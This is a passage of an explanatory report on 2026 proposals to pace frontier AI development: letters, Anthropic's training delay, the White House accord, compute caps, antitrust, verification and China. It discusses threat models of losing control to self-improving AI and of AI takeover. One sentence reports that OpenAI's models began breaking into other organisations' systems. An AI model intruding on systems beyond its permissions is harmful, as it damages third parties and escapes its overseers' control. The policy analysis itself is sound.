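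*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a letter signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google. None of them committed to slowing down, and the letter describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the letter would help create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge has some value in a stag hunt, where each player needs to know that the others see the danger too.

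**September.** Amodei then proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed only to the step on evaluators, and asked companies and governments to take the other two. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction.

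Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI too, but said that pacing did not mean stopping. He wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", as quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. The companies had also privately discussed a new safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

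Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to put internal controls on their models, create an internal team to check those controls, use an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee provide oversight. They also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards.

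The accord creates no legal duties and contains no commitment to slow down. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg could sign it less than two weeks after news of his opposition to a coordinated slowdown because signing didn't commit Meta to one.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also impose a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build the next one, and block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities.

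Amodei also announced that Anthropic, without a law requiring it, had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Amodei said he could extend the delay if safety and security work had not progressed enough by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

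Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI responded by repeating its own call for guardrails.

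The six companies gave the White House a schedule for the measures in the accord. By 31 December they are to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

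### Which offers count towards the threshold?

Audits may make each model safer and could slow a company slightly. But a developer counts towards k only if it slows down, and it can pass every audit while still training more capable models as fast as possible.

| Measure | Who is involved | Status | Does it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI | Promised; Anthropic has started | Not directly |
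| Controls, audits and board oversight | Six companies | Voluntary, with deadlines | Not directly |
| Pause if others verifiably pause | Anthropic | Expected, not promised | Not yet |
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic | Under way | Yes, briefly |
| 14-day wait before research use | Anthropic | Experiment | Slightly |
| Pause in general releases | Anthropic | Under way | Delays release, not necessarily research |
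| 60- to 90-day wait before research use | All companies near the frontier | Proposed for a law | Only if the law passes |

Of these measures, only Anthropic's currently slow anyone down, so one of the five developers is holding back, for at least six weeks. Even a six-month delay would require much more than that.

A single developer's restraint could still encourage others. In the example where three of five must pause, a firm commitment by one lowers the tipping point for the other four from 29 to about 10 per cent, so they need very little confidence in one another before pausing makes sense. But if all five must pause, the tipping point falls only from 71 to 63 per cent. Anthropic's delay is a much weaker signal than the firm commitment assumed here, because it is short and the company can end it at will.

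Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the point where Anthropic loses control. Six 14-day waits would then delay that loss of control by 84 days, even if no progress happened during them.

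On the same generous assumption, the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes writing into law would gain 12 to 18 months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested in August that companies should use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which would gain four and a half years. These figures are upper limits because researchers would keep working with older models during each wait, and it becomes less plausible that they would make no progress as the wait gets longer.

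Häggström, like others who want developers to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic answers that a lone pause would mainly change which company is in front, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The example supports Anthropic on the direct effect, since one pause averts nothing if the threshold isn't reached. It doesn't show whether a dramatic stop by a leading company would change what rivals and governments do next, which Häggström's side is relying on.

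### A cap on computing power

Most of these offers don't specify how much of a slowdown would be enough. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published by the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that each company devote at most 15 per cent of its computing power to making models more capable and use the rest for other purposes, such as serving customers and safety research.

To check compliance with a 15 per cent cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research, a company would log every job that runs on its chips, classify each job by whether it contributes to capabilities, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research, so the cap would cut that share by more than three quarters.

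They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (extremely fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to build something more durable. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

The proposal gives every developer the same visible share to aim for, as an equal split does in provision-point experiments. But the cap would become less effective over time, because a company that doubled its total computing power could double its capabilities research without breaking it. A one-year delay would also use up at least the whole American lead, unless Chinese developers joined or slowed down because they had no models to copy.

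### Would an agreement be legal?

In the United States, an agreement between competitors to slow down might break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause this way, since rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products.

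Safety might not be an adequate defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of price competition. A court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market. But a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused, so its lawyers may not want to test the defense in court.

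The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. If each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor that can trigger pauses, the arrangement is still risky but easier to defend than a formal pact among the companies, which carries the most risk. Felstead concludes that notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold but also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

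Altman says that OpenAI doesn't need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is fair for a company's own precautions, so a developer that could slow down alone can't use antitrust law as an excuse. But a joint commitment still carries antitrust risk, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

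Felstead suggests the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could explain when courts should weigh the benefits of a pause. A law requiring developers to stop at set capability levels would largely solve the antitrust problem, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. In June, Felstead thought such a law was unlikely in the near term. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues believe the US government could already, with little preparation, make American companies pace their work.

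### Could anyone check?

Anthropic considers a slowdown in AI much harder to monitor than most arms control agreements. Companies can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, the equipment has many innocent uses, and whoever secretly continues may take the lead. Rivals verified each other's restraint under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic notes that such arrangements took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposed slowdown an extremely complex form of arms control.

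Companies that have agreed to let inspectors in are easier to check. Amodei models the embedded evaluators on the supervisors who work inside banks, and he regards them as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. They could confirm, for example, that nobody at Anthropic used a new model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. The theory of hidden progress implies that rivals need to learn of a breach while they can still respond. Evaluators working inside a company should notice one sooner than outsiders would.

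Evaluators would still have to know how all the computing power was used. Larsen and Dean note that a company could obey a restriction on some of its chips and misreport the others, so they think nearly every pacing plan would benefit from audited disclosures. They admit that the line between capabilities and safety research is blurry. The auditors in the White House accord instead check whether safety controls work. Their role could expand, but none of the December deadlines concerns computing power or speed.

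Developers also need a shared measure of progress. Parekh reports that Amodei credited OpenAI for a new measure of capability based on perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. On 8 December, a headline in Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) described the two companies as agreeing on measuring but not on the limit. They could use a common measure to see how close they were to a limit, but they would have to agree on the limit first.

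### Would China join?

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, argues that slowing down just lets adversaries catch up. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China was similarly changing their mind. China's apparent lack of interest in slowing down matters less than it seems for a delay of a few months, because the American developers can give up part of their lead and still be ahead. It is probably the largest obstacle to a delay much longer than a year.

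Amodei proposes starting with what both sides would find easiest. He considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argues that each side would lose little strategically by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares this to treaties that capped missiles while leaving each country its deterrent. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but much less than a speed limit.

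In the meantime, Amodei wants to keep export controls on China. The controls could lengthen the American lead and so leave more time for a domestic slowdown, but they may also make Chinese leaders more doubtful that the United States wants joint restraint rather than a permanent advantage.

Lifland would instead have American developers pause AI research as soon as possible, before negotiating, partly to show China that they were serious. The United States would then try very hard to reach an agreement. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause is meant to influence China's choice, whereas Amodei would protect the American lead until China agrees. Both plans depend on guesses about how the Chinese government would respond.

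### Investors and motives

Commercial pressure is another reason to expect little restraint. But Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei announced the delay, even though the company had joined the stock market less than two weeks earlier and might have feared a fall. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a jump. In the terms of the example, a short pause may cost less than 5. However, one day's trading after the announcement of a six-week delay is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year of slower progress while rivals kept going.

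OpenAI instead postponed its own stock market debut. Altman said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would be better off doing it as a private company. Basu reports that OpenAI was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

Some critics suspect that the leading developers want rules that would protect them from competition. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable in principle, because cartels raise their profits by agreeing to limit output. Felstead wants a legal route to a coordinated pause, with conditions that would stop companies from using it as cover for collusion.

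Parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain that way. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and holding back the leaders would give smaller rivals time to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also opposes letting federal law override most stricter state laws, and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm they cause. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. But tighter export controls on China would clearly help Anthropic against its foreign competitors.

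Other critics think the companies are too eager to race. Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them. He concedes that being ahead helps this strategy but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence as well as to better safety practices, and he considers even its best practices woefully inadequate. OpenAI's record gives critics more reason for doubt. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

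A developer's pause counts towards the threshold k whatever its motives, but those motives affect how long the pause is likely to last. Anthropic has slowed down when the delay was short and its share price rose. None of the five developers has yet shown that it would hold back for months while falling behind the others.
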